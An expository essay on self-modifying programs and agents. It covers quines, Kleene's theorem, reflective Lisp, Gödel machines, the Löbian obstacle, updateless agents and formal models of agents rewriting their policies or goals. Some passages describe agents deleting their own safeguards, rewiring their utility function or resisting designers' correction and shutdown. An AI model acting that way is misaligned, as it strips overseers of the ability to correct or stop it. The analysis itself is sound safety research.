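In the first case, the machine still has a perfect description of its undamaged self, but the parts that could use the description no longer work. The constructor, copier and controller are vital, and a correct self-model does not make up for their loss. The second case shows that testing can miss damage. Someone who watched the altered machine through a whole cycle of reproduction would see nothing wrong, because the damage has no effect until its offspring try to reproduce.

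The tape also cannot be used to detect damage, because it describes the machine as designed and stays the same when the constructor breaks. Von Neumann described how engineers of his day found a fault in a computer by dividing it in two, determining which half had made the error, and repeating the process on that half. With one fault among 1,000 parts, this takes about ten rounds. It becomes much harder with two or three faults and fails when there are many, which is why designers made computers stop at the first error. He suspected that living things survive far more errors because they can watch and reorganise themselves.

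### Quines and Kleene's theorem

A *quine* is a program whose output is its own source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match the parts of a quine with those of von Neumann's machine. Here is one in the programming language Python, slightly shorter than theirs:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template, which the program stores as c. The expression c % c replaces the marker %r with the template itself, in quotation marks, and turns the double percent sign into a single one, which produces the whole line. The template is 21 characters long and the program 41, so the program contains a full description of itself without containing a full copy. Like von Neumann's tape, the template serves once as instructions and once as data.

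The quine describes its own text but not the Python interpreter it needs to run, so whether its self-description counts as complete depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that programs can do much more with their own code than print it. Give every program a number, and write φ_e for the function that program e computes. Let f be any computable rule that turns each program number into another program number. Then there is a program e such that

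φ_e ≃ φ_{f(e)}

where ≃ means that the two programs give the same output for every input, or both give none. In words, whatever systematic change f makes to programs, some program behaves exactly like its own changed version. The proof takes three steps.

1. For any program u, let d(u) be a program that runs u with u's own number as input, treats the result as the number of another program, and runs that program. Writing d(u) down is a mechanical task, even if running it would never finish.
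2. Computing d(u) and then applying f is also a mechanical task, so some program v does it. Given u, v returns f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). Running e means running v on its own number, which gives f(d(v)), or f(e), and then running program f(e). So e does whatever f(e) does.

To get a quine, let f turn each program x into a program that prints x. The theorem then supplies a program e that does what f(e) does, which is print e. If f instead turns x into a program that counts the characters in x, the theorem supplies a program that outputs its own length. Any program can therefore include a step that obtains its own source code.

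The program the theorem supplies may be useless, though. Suppose f turns x into a program that runs x and adds one to the answer. The corresponding e would have to output a number one greater than its own output, so it never outputs anything.

### A description that stays connected to the program

If someone adds a comment to the end of the quine above, the program will still print the line without the comment. Its self-description is now false, and nothing in the program will correct it. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that a system needs more than a description of itself to reason about itself. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) compares a system whose self-description isn't connected to it to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that the lecture applies to him.

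Smith's remedy is a *causal connection* in both directions, so that changes in the system change the description and changes in the description change the system. He gives the example of someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. They need to know what they were doing when they capsized, which a general description of themselves would not tell them. Their conclusions must also affect how they paddle when they get back in. The shore represents the vantage point a system needs while it examines itself.

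Programmers already had many programs that described their own language. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and people often wrote interpreters for Lisp in Lisp. Such an interpreter gives the right results when it runs an entire program, but it is only a model of the interpreter that runs it. For example, it cannot look up a value that the underlying interpreter has given a variable.

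Smith designed a version of the language, 3-Lisp, to close this gap. An interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, another runs that interpreter, and so on without limit. A program can call a *reflective procedure*, which runs one level up, as though it were part of the interpreter. The procedure receives the expressions it was called with, along with records of what every variable currently stands for and what the program still has to do. It can change these and then let the program continue. Programmers can use this to abort or redefine a call already in progress.

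A real computer can run 3-Lisp even though the infinite tower resembles the endless series that made self-description look impossible. Only a finite number of levels contain anything out of the ordinary, so the computer can keep track of those and ignore the rest.

Pattie Maes, another computer scientist, stressed in 1987 that a self-representation must affect the system's behaviour, as Koch recounts. For example, a program that steers a robot arm stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. In a reflective system, the program represents itself in this way.

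A causal connection can keep a self-model up to date. Without one, the list of vital parts on Viking Lander 1 would have gone out of date when a receiver failed. But the connection updates only what the self-model covers. 3-Lisp describes a program in terms of variables and remaining steps, so a reflective procedure can determine what a variable stands for but not whether a sorting routine sorts correctly. On the lander, a connected self-model might have recorded the loss of the receiver without showing that the pointing program had become vital. The connection also adds a risk, because a mistake in the revised description immediately becomes a mistake in the system. Smith notes that programmers have their debugging tools avoid disturbing the records that the tools themselves rely on.

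### A program that simulates, evaluates and rewrites itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang wanted to know what a system needs in order to keep improving itself without human help. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that works on its own code in three stages:

1. A simulator runs the code for at most T steps and records what happens.
2. An evaluator turns the record into a verdict, such as a score.
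3. A modifier uses the verdict and the original code to produce new code, which then runs in its place.

The simulated program starts to simulate itself in turn, but the time limit ensures that the simulation ends. Zhang and colleagues call the self-simulation *introspection*, although anyone with a copy of the code could run the same simulation and learn just as much.

Their use of Kleene's theorem needs a small repair. They apply it directly to the rule that turns a program into its modified version. Read literally, this gives a program that already behaves exactly like its modified version, so the modification doesn't change its behavior. They need a program that *outputs* its modified version, which the theorem gives when applied to a function that turns any program x into a program that prints the modified x.

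The resulting program has two main parts, a body that does the work and a description from which it can reconstruct its full code. After each edit to the body, it generates a new description to match. The most delicate edit is to the code that does the editing, because overwriting instructions while they are running would usually break the program. In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the program stores the new editing code as inactive data, passes control to it, and only then overwrites the old code. Like von Neumann's constructor, it never works on a part that is running, so it has to know which part that is.

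### Does complete self-modification require self-description?

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on the necessity of reflective structure comes close to the claim about self-knowledge. It concerns systems that can write any content into any part of their own code. It holds that a finite system with this power must contain a description of its whole body, together with machinery that can read the description, provided that two assumptions hold:

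- *Self-containment*: nobody outside gives the system any of its own code.
- *Directedness*: the system itself computes each change from the information available to it.

A system that can make any edit can also make an empty one, in which it outputs its own code unchanged, so it must be able to produce its complete code. Since no part of a finite text can contain an exact copy of the whole, the system must store a description in some other form and expand it, as a quine does.

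Each assumption allows an exception. A system that receives its code from outside does not need to store a description. Zhang and colleagues count a hardware instruction that reads out the code as outside help, and the same reasoning applies to an ordinary program that opens its own source file. This first exception therefore covers most practical cases, including the small language model that edited its weights using a catalogue from the experimenters. The second exception is blind change, such as random mutation, which can alter any part of a system.

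The proof also assumes that a system changes itself by outputting an entire new version. Many real systems instead change in place. A program that writes the number 7 into one memory cell does not have to read or reproduce the others. Such a program could be able to overwrite any cell without being able to output its own code, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Another difficulty is that no system can meet the definition of complete self-modification. The definition requires the system to be able to write anything anywhere and still have the same power afterwards, but a system that erased its own editing code would lose that power. The proof still holds if the definition covers only edits that leave the editing code working. But then the system or its designer has to tell those edits apart from the others, which is the problem that the claim about self-knowledge began with.

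The theorem concerns how much of itself a system can rewrite, and safety often requires limiting that ability. An agent that meets every condition of the theorem could use its complete self-description to delete its own safeguards. If an agent can alter only its list of restaurant recommendations, it does not need a description of the rest of its code.

Zhang and colleagues draw a similar warning from another of their theorems, that a program of their type can reach any code through a series of self-modifications. They conclude that no safety rule written into the program is secure, because the program could rewrite both the rule and the evaluator that protects it. Unconditional protection has to come from something the program cannot alter, such as hardware or human oversight. Wang and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about the gate that approves an agent's changes.

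The theorem shows only that this type of program does not guarantee that a safety rule will survive, not that a particular program will ever remove one. In the proof, the mathematician can choose a suitable modifier at each stage, together with an evaluator that accepts everything. A program with its own fixed modifier follows only one path. If the modifier always returns the code unchanged, the program will never reach any other code, and if the modifier never changes the safety rule or itself, the rule will stay in place.

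### The conjecture about sustained improvement

Zhang and colleagues' main thesis goes beyond these theorems. They conjecture that there is an *introspection threshold*, and that only a system with the self-simulating structure described above can keep modifying itself without human intervention. Their informal version adds that systems below the threshold accumulate errors or stop improving, while those at or above it keep improving. They have no way to measure the threshold, and they accept that the right structure does not by itself guarantee better performance.

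The idea comes from von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that this threshold was in the millions of parts. As evidence for a similar threshold in AI, Zhang and colleagues cite language models that stop improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers. Poor self-models might explain this, but so might poor feedback. The paper also notes that models can deteriorate from training on their own output, however good their self-models are.

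Evolution is a problem for the conjecture. Organisms have the two-part structure, with a genome that cells both copy and interpret. They do not simulate themselves or choose their mutations, yet their descendants have become far more complex. Zhang and colleagues assign blind mutation to von Neumann's degenerative regime, below the threshold. But von Neumann's own example of a useful mutation was a random change to the description of D, in a machine that could already reproduce. Most mutations in the vital parts are fatal, so this kind of progress depends on a population that can survive the losses, which a single agent with no copies does not have.

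### Why having the code is not enough

Even an agent with a perfect copy of its code may be unable to tell whether a change would improve it. Zhang and colleagues prove this from Rice's theorem, a standard result about what programs can determine about other programs. Suppose a program counts as good if its performance reaches a fixed level, which some programs reach and others do not. Then no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is good.

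An agent may have every character of a program's code and still not know what will happen when it runs. For any program P, one can write a new program, perhaps only a few lines longer, that first runs P, ignores the result, and then does some useful job perfectly. The new program is good if P eventually finishes and useless if P runs forever. A procedure that could tell whether any program is good could therefore also tell whether any given P finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

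Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating only the first T steps. The evaluator then always reaches a verdict, but it cannot detect a fault that first appears after step T.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about *every* program, so it is less discouraging for safety than it may seem. Programmers can often prove that a particular change is harmless, for example that a faster sorting routine always gives the same results as the old one. An evaluator could accept only changes with such a proof. It would reject some real improvements, but if its assumptions were true, it would never accept a harmful change. Zhang and colleagues show that their program becomes equivalent to the Gödel machine when its evaluator requires a proof of benefit and its modifier searches for such proofs.

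## The Gödel machine, which must prove each change to itself is good

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth more than leaving the code alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. The design is the strictest form of the claim that safe self-modification requires self-knowledge, because the machine must derive the effect of each change from a description of itself before making it.

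The machine starts with two programs. One acts on the world, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs that some replacement would do better. "Better" means a higher value of a utility function u, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

### What the machine knows about itself

The search for proofs begins from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. They describe:

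- the hardware, for example that the pointer to the current instruction moves from n to n + 1 unless the program calls for a jump
- the machine's own initial code
- whatever its designers know about the environment, which may be only a range of possibilities
- the rewards, the cost of each operation and the utility function
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory

The machine's axioms can include its own code without an endless regress, for the same reason that a quine can print itself. From these axioms the machine can work out what any program, including its own proof searcher, will do from one step to the next. Its self-model is therefore a complete record of where everything is, but the machine has to derive what the parts are for and what changing them would cause.

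The machine can also read its own memory while it runs. One instruction copies the current contents of part of memory into the proof, for instance as the theorem that bits 6 to 9 read 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. This is often faster than deriving the value. But reading some values changes them. The instruction pointer, for example, changes many times while a program tries to read it. The copying instruction therefore checks whether that part of memory might change during the reading, and does nothing if it might. Von Neumann had the same worry about a machine that examines its own working parts, and avoided the problem by using a tape that doesn't change while it is being read.

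### Searching for a proof

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls *proof techniques*. A proof technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, record an observation or propose a replacement program. None of its instructions can add an invalid step, so the machine never has to check a finished proof for logical errors.

Each technique w starts with a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. In phase i of the search, the machine runs every technique whose probability is at least 1/2^i, for 2^i × P(w) steps. Every technique therefore runs eventually, and more probable ones get more time. For example, a technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.

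The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a *target theorem*:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking takes time. If the machine can still meet the deadline, it waits until t and hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything except a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

### The sense in which a rewrite is optimal

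A machine that does not switch keeps searching and may find something better later. The value of not switching therefore includes the value of every replacement it would go on to find.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. It can prove that within 20 steps its searcher will find a program that earns 5 per step. Waiting for that program is then worth 20 × 1 + 80 × 5, or 420. A replacement that earns 2 per step but deletes the searcher is worth only 200, so the machine rejects it, even though it would double the current reward per step. A replacement that earns 2 per step and leaves the searcher running is worth 20 × 2 + 80 × 5, or 440, so the machine accepts it.

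Schmidhuber calls accepted rewrites *globally optimal*, meaning that starting the rewrite now is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce. Much better programs may exist that the searcher would never find. The result also depends on the utility function and the axioms, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent.

The same comparison applies to changes to any part of the machine. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It can also delete its proof searcher. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the most rewarding policy is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible, so searching for proofs wastes time. A Gödel machine in such an environment would delete the searcher to increase its utility, and would lose its ability to find and repair its own errors.

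Schmidhuber also argues against replacing the proofs with tests. The goal is to maximize reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, so fully testing one program would use up that lifetime. Shorter tests are possible, but then someone has to justify concluding that a program that does well for a week will do well for a century.

### What the source code leaves unknown

Like any program, a Gödel machine cannot always work out what its own code will eventually do. It also cannot prove that its own method of proof is reliable. The second limit causes more trouble because most interesting rewrites produce a successor that still acts on proofs.

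A machine that runs a nuclear reactor and must keep the temperature below a limit might consider building a successor that thinks twice as fast but has the same axioms and the same rule, "act only on a proof of safety". The successor would be useful mainly because it would find actions that the present machine has not thought of. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, therefore requires that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. An agent is *tiling* if it will approve successors that share its design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

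The system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, so it cannot conclude that a successor is safe just because the successor acts only when it has a proof of safety. Approval looks easy to a person because the person takes for granted that the system's proofs can be trusted.

Write T for the proof system and □φ for the statement that T proves φ. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any system with the usual axioms of arithmetic:

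If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof, φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Make a new system T′ by adding "φ is false" to T as an axiom. T′ then proves that T has no proof of φ.
3. T has no proof of φ exactly when T′ is consistent. So T′ proves its own consistency.
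4. By Gödel's result, T′ is inconsistent. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore produces a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

Let a be any action the reactor's successor can take, and let safe(a) be the statement that the temperature stays below the limit if the successor takes a.

1. From the successor's code, the machine can prove that the successor takes a only if T proves safe(a).
2. To conclude that the successor is safe whatever it does, the machine needs □safe(a) → safe(a) for every a.
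3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular a only if T also proves safe(a).
4. So the machine can approve its successor by this route only if it can already prove that every action is safe, including pulling out all the control rods. If one of the actions is dangerous, T would have to prove something false.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*. It remains even when proofs are limited in length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, in which a statement that would follow from its own short proof does have a short proof, once the length limit is high enough. The paper applies this to a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within the limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies face each other, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, and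 the theorem guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate.

The obstacle affects even Schmidhuber's example of an easy rewrite, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If the faster searcher only reached the same results sooner, the machine could perhaps prove that the change is an improvement. But a faster searcher also finds proofs that the old one would never have had time for, and the machine makes further rewrites based on them. To show that those extra rewrites are improvements, the machine would have to rely on the soundness of its own axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem can assume that the axioms are consistent because he is reasoning about the machine from outside. This argument is informal, and it leaves open whether a Gödel machine could justify the faster searcher in some other way, but it does rule out the justification that persuades most people, which is to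 trust the axioms.

### A chain of weaker successors

A machine can still justify relying on a proof system weaker than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the corresponding axioms about T₁.

| Generation | Proof system | Which of these systems it can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
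| Original machine | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
| Its successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| The successor's successor | T₀ | None |

The reactor's machine can replace itself twice by this method. The third generation may have faster hardware and better algorithms than the first, but it can verify only fragments of ordinary arithmetic. Yudkowsky compared the strength of the proof system to a telomere, the chromosome cap that shortens as cells divide.

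Designers could start with a stronger system, even one that justifies trust in every Tₙ, so that the first machine chooses n when it builds its successor. But n is finite, and the countdown starts from n. Adding further levels above that system only postpones the choice, and the chain still ends after finitely many steps. Yet nothing is wrong with the later machines, and an engineer who trusts arithmetic would see no reason for them to use less of it.

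People replace their computers and change their habits of thought all the time without proving that their reasoning is sound. They act on confidence they can later revise, whereas the Gödel machine treats a theorem as settled. Some of the proposed repairs also rely on revisable confidence.

### Three repairs

The mathematician Benja Fallenstein's repair, *parametric polymorphism*, still requires an agent to prove that an action is safe before taking it, but only for κ steps, where κ is a symbol in the proof system for an unspecified whole number. The system has one additional kind of axiom: if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the same statement holds for κ − 1.

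The reactor's machine can now reason about a successor that uses the same system. The successor takes an action only if it has proved the action safe for κ steps, so by the new axiom its actions are safe for at least κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, which the machine can check directly. This gives the κ steps of safety that the machine had to prove, and the successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

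An outside mathematician can see that the new axiom does no harm. When κ is 0 it has no effect, and if the system's theorems are true for one value of κ, the axiom is true for the next. The theorems therefore hold for every κ, and the reactor is safe indefinitely. The machine itself cannot conclude that the reactor is safe indefinitely. Although it has a line of identical descendants, its guarantee covers only some unspecified finite number of steps. Such a guarantee suits a goal like avoiding disaster better than one that must be achieved at some distant date.

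*Probabilistic reflection*, which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed in 2013, replaces proofs with probabilities. If the agent gives φ a probability P(φ) strictly between a and b, it is certain that it does so:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The agent thus knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. For example, it gives the sentence "my probability for this sentence is less than 1" probability 1, but is certain that the probability it gave is very slightly below 1. The error is smaller than any amount the agent could measure, and allowing it avoids the contradiction that exact self-knowledge would cause. However, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that the system is not computationally feasible.

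*Logical induction*, a 2016 proposal by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, can run on a computer, though very slowly. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them, setting prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In the long run, such a reasoner trusts its later self. Given that it will later assign φ a probability above 0.9, it assigns φ roughly 0.9 or more now. This resembles the step from "I will find a proof" to "it is true", which Löb's theorem blocks for proofs. But the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the result covers only a later self that has run the same algorithm for longer, not a successor with a different algorithm.

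### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

These repairs concern what an agent may believe, but an agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility will leave its later decisions unchanged. They say an agent *trusts* a later version of itself if it can modify that version but does not prefer to.

Many decision rules fail this test. Suppose that a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary agent refuses. It therefore has a reason, before the flip, to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. Demski and colleagues study *updateless decision theory*, which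 recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. The agent has to know that its later actions will come from the same decision rule, but not what those actions will be, so the proof requires only quite abstract self-knowledge.

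Other assumptions are much stronger. The agent must be able to estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it knew what the choice was, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Each self-modification comes with an exact list of what it changes, always works, alters the response to only one situation, and cannot trigger further self-modifications. The agent is therefore assumed to have the knowledge of location, and much of the knowledge of consequences, that a real agent would have to acquire. The theorem is also about whether the agent sees an advantage in changing itself, and an agent that sees none might still be bad at it.

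A second, more recent paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes some of these assumptions. According to the January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*, it drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is closer to the situation of an agent made of the same material as its surroundings.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent with imperfect self-knowledge. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, then no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. Errors about its own decision rule add to this margin. Bad self-knowledge can therefore make a pointless rewrite look attractive, but only by an amount limited by the size of the error. The paper gives conditions under which the errors shrink towards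 zero on average as the agent learns. One version requires the agent to explore, which is worrying if some of the things it might try would damage a vital part. Demski and colleagues raise the related problem that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because most of the consequences are always still to come.

It is unclear how far these results will extend. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suspects that an updateless agent would in fact choose a successor with a different decision theory. Demski is working towards another theorem, but reports in *Coherent Care* that it is difficult to narrow many ideas down to an achievable next step.

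### Rice's theorem and code that one understands

Yudkowsky once claimed that a modular, cleanly designed AI could upgrade itself a billion times in succession with deterministic guarantees of correctness. A reader objected that the halting problem makes this impossible, since no intelligent system can know how it would react to everything. Yudkowsky replied that Rice's theorem does not stop people from knowing that 2 + 3 = 5, because programmers work with "special chosen cases of code that we do understand".

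Schmidhuber gives much the same answer and adds that the infinite range of cases in Rice's theorem matters little to a machine with a finite lifetime.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the objection to systems that keep changing. It argues that no general procedure can decide whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. The same problem applies to a supervisor that can modify itself, and to any self-modifying supervisor above it. Each change therefore needs a new safety certificate, with no general guarantee of getting one before the change takes effect. If certification is left until afterwards, the new system is already acting without it.

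The Gödel machine avoids this by staying as it is until it has a proof. A tower of supervisors is also not the only way to check one, because a proof checker can be a short program that never changes. (A Gödel machine may rewrite its own checker, but someone could build one that may not.)

Yudkowsky's reply is good, but in it he concedes most of the claim about self-knowledge. If an agent is safe because it makes only changes it understands, its understanding limits how much it can change itself. That restriction excludes few useful changes to a sorting routine, but it might exclude nearly every useful change to a trained neural network, which has millions or billions of weights that nobody chose to be easy to understand.

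The reader who raised the halting problem had another doubt, which the reply doesn't address. An agent might prove that a new module for arithmetic on enormous numbers always gives the right answer. But this wouldn't prove that the module improves the agent, because that depends on how the module interacts with all the other parts and with an unpredictable world.

### Finding a proof, and relying on its axioms

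The Gödel machine's initial searcher is extremely slow. Suppose the language for proof techniques has 10 instructions, and the shortest technique that proves a useful target theorem is 100 instructions long. The search assigns that technique a probability of 1 in 10^100, so it takes roughly 10^100 times as long as running the technique alone. Schmidhuber's result that the searcher is as fast as possible ignores constant factors, including this one. The machine may later install a faster searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the slow one. Schmidhuber suggests supplying useful theorems at the start so that the machine doesn't have to rediscover them.

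Automated provers are far stronger now than they were in 2003, and one could replace the original proof searcher. It would still have to prove that making a change now would yield more expected reward over the machine's remaining life than continuing to search. Engineers can rarely argue for an improvement in those terms, even informally. Builders of practical self-improving systems have given up on such proofs, as Zhang and colleagues observe, and mostly rely on measured performance.

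When the machine does find a proof, the conclusion is only as reliable as the axioms. Suppose Viking Lander 1 had carried a Gödel machine whose axioms described two working receivers. After one receiver failed, the machine might still have validly proved that overwriting the antenna program was harmless.

The utility function can also be wrong, because it may only approximate what the designers want. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a self-improving system's score on the true objective can fall because its proxy differs from that objective, even if the system never changes its goals. A proof that a rewrite raises u would not reveal this difference.

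Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability, so each rewrite again carries a small risk. If the risks are independent, a 90% chance of getting through Yudkowsky's billion upgrades without a fatal one requires a risk of no more than about 1 in 10 billion per upgrade. The axioms about the hardware would have to be at least that reliable, and engineers can check this only by measuring the hardware.

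## Agents that misjudge what their own changes will do

A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is good. Most agents would have to rely on an estimate, which may be wrong. Even so, Omohundro (2008) made an influential argument in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants to win at chess will win more games if its later versions also want to win, so it has no reason to give itself a different goal. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals.

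The argument assumes that the agent foresees how its later versions will behave and judges their behaviour by its present goals. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues formalise the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and show what happens when either assumption fails.

### Three ways to value a change

In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less by multiplying a score n steps away by γⁿ.

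Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they calculate the value of an action.

| Agent | Value of an action | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u(new) + γV(π now)] | The new one | Present or new (the result is the same) |
| Ignorant | E[u(now) + γV(π now)] | The present one | The present one |
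| Realistic | E[u(now) + γV(π new)] | The present one | The new one |

Here E is an average over the ways the world might respond, π is a policy, and V is the value of everything that follows.

The *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to install a utility function that always returns 1, because this gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that resets its utility function to rate every position as perfect. The program goes wrong because it judges this change by the new utility function instead of the old one. Better self-knowledge would not stop it, since it has correctly foreseen what the command will do to its scores. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its scores,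 and may be hard to stop.

The *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts that future as if its current policy will always choose its actions, even if it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent assigns the same value to any two plans that take the same actions in the world and differ only in the policy they install, so it is indifferent between keeping a good policy and installing a terrible one.

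One of their examples of accidental self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. I use invented numbers to illustrate how a rover that doesn't foresee the damage might do this. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose the rover earns a reward of 0.5 per step by collecting samples, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. On the first step only, it can drive over some rocks to reach a better sample, worth 0.6. The jolt would damage its computer, and the rover would never move again.

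- The rover expects its present policy to continue, so it values the rocks at 0.6 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.1.
- It values the safe route at 5, so it drives over the rocks.
- The true value of driving over the rocks is 0.6.

In the theorem, the agent is only indifferent to the harmful change, but here a slightly better sample is enough to make it prefer the change.

The rover might even predict that the jolt will damage its computer. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a model of the world that includes self-modification and still calculate values in the ignorant way. Its self-model would then be correct but would not affect its choice, so the change would be blind in Koch's sense.

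The *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that the policy it installs will choose its later actions. A realistic rover would value the rocks at 0.6 and avoid them. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act as well as the first would have, judged by the original utility function. An agent that has acted optimally so far will reject a replacement policy that would act badly after some observation. Every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so the replacement has a lower expected value than the present policy. A replacement may still be bad in situations that the agent's own actions never bring about.

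Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. The "if" half is a theorem about agents that already know exactly what each change does, whereas a real agent has to learn this. The "only if" half comes from comparing three designs and may not hold for others. For example, a utility function that penalised every self-modification would also deter harmful ones. Everitt and colleagues would rather not rely on this, because it would discourage useful changes too, such as a faster way to compute the same behaviour. The agent would also have to recognise which of its actions are self-modifications, which the ignorant rover fails to do because it thinks it is only collecting a sample.

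If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction makes things worse by the original function. If they want it to learn its goals gradually, it may stop learning and keep the goals it has. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers the expected score.

### Which errors grow?

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to agents that only come close. They study four imperfections:

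- *Imperfect optimisation*: the agent chooses actions whose value is within ε of the best available.
- *A wrong utility function*: its scores differ from the correct ones by up to ε at each step.
- *Wrong beliefs*: the probabilities it gives to what it will observe are off by up to ε.
- *Impatience*: its discount factor is lower than the correct one.

Only imperfect optimisation gets worse through self-modification. By step t, the expected loss of value from that step on can reach

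min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

This follows because discounting shrinks distant losses. If a change causes a loss of δ from step t onwards, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent makes its first choice. The agent may accept any plan whose discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches the most the agent can lose.

A self-modifying agent needs to be within ε of the best only when it installs its successor, so the successor can behave far worse, as long as it does so late enough. An agent that cannot change its policy stays within ε because it makes every choice with the same slightly imperfect procedure.

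The table gives the most value an agent can lose from a given step onwards under these formulas. The discount factor is 0.9, so the agent's value is at most 10, and each error is 0.01.

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Utility function off by up to 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

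Imperfect optimisation starts as the least harmful of the three flaws but ends in the loss of all value. The losses from the other flaws stay constant. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function chooses successors that are optimal by that same function, so by the theorem about realistic agents, its behaviour never gets worse as judged by that function. The function also stays as close to the correct one as it was at the start. The same reasoning covers wrong beliefs and impatience.

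A constant loss can still be very large. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 when the correct one is 0.999. It will slightly prefer scoring 1 per step for 69 steps and 0 afterwards to scoring 0 for 69 steps and 1 per step forever after. Under the correct discount factor, the first option is worth about 67 and the second about 933.

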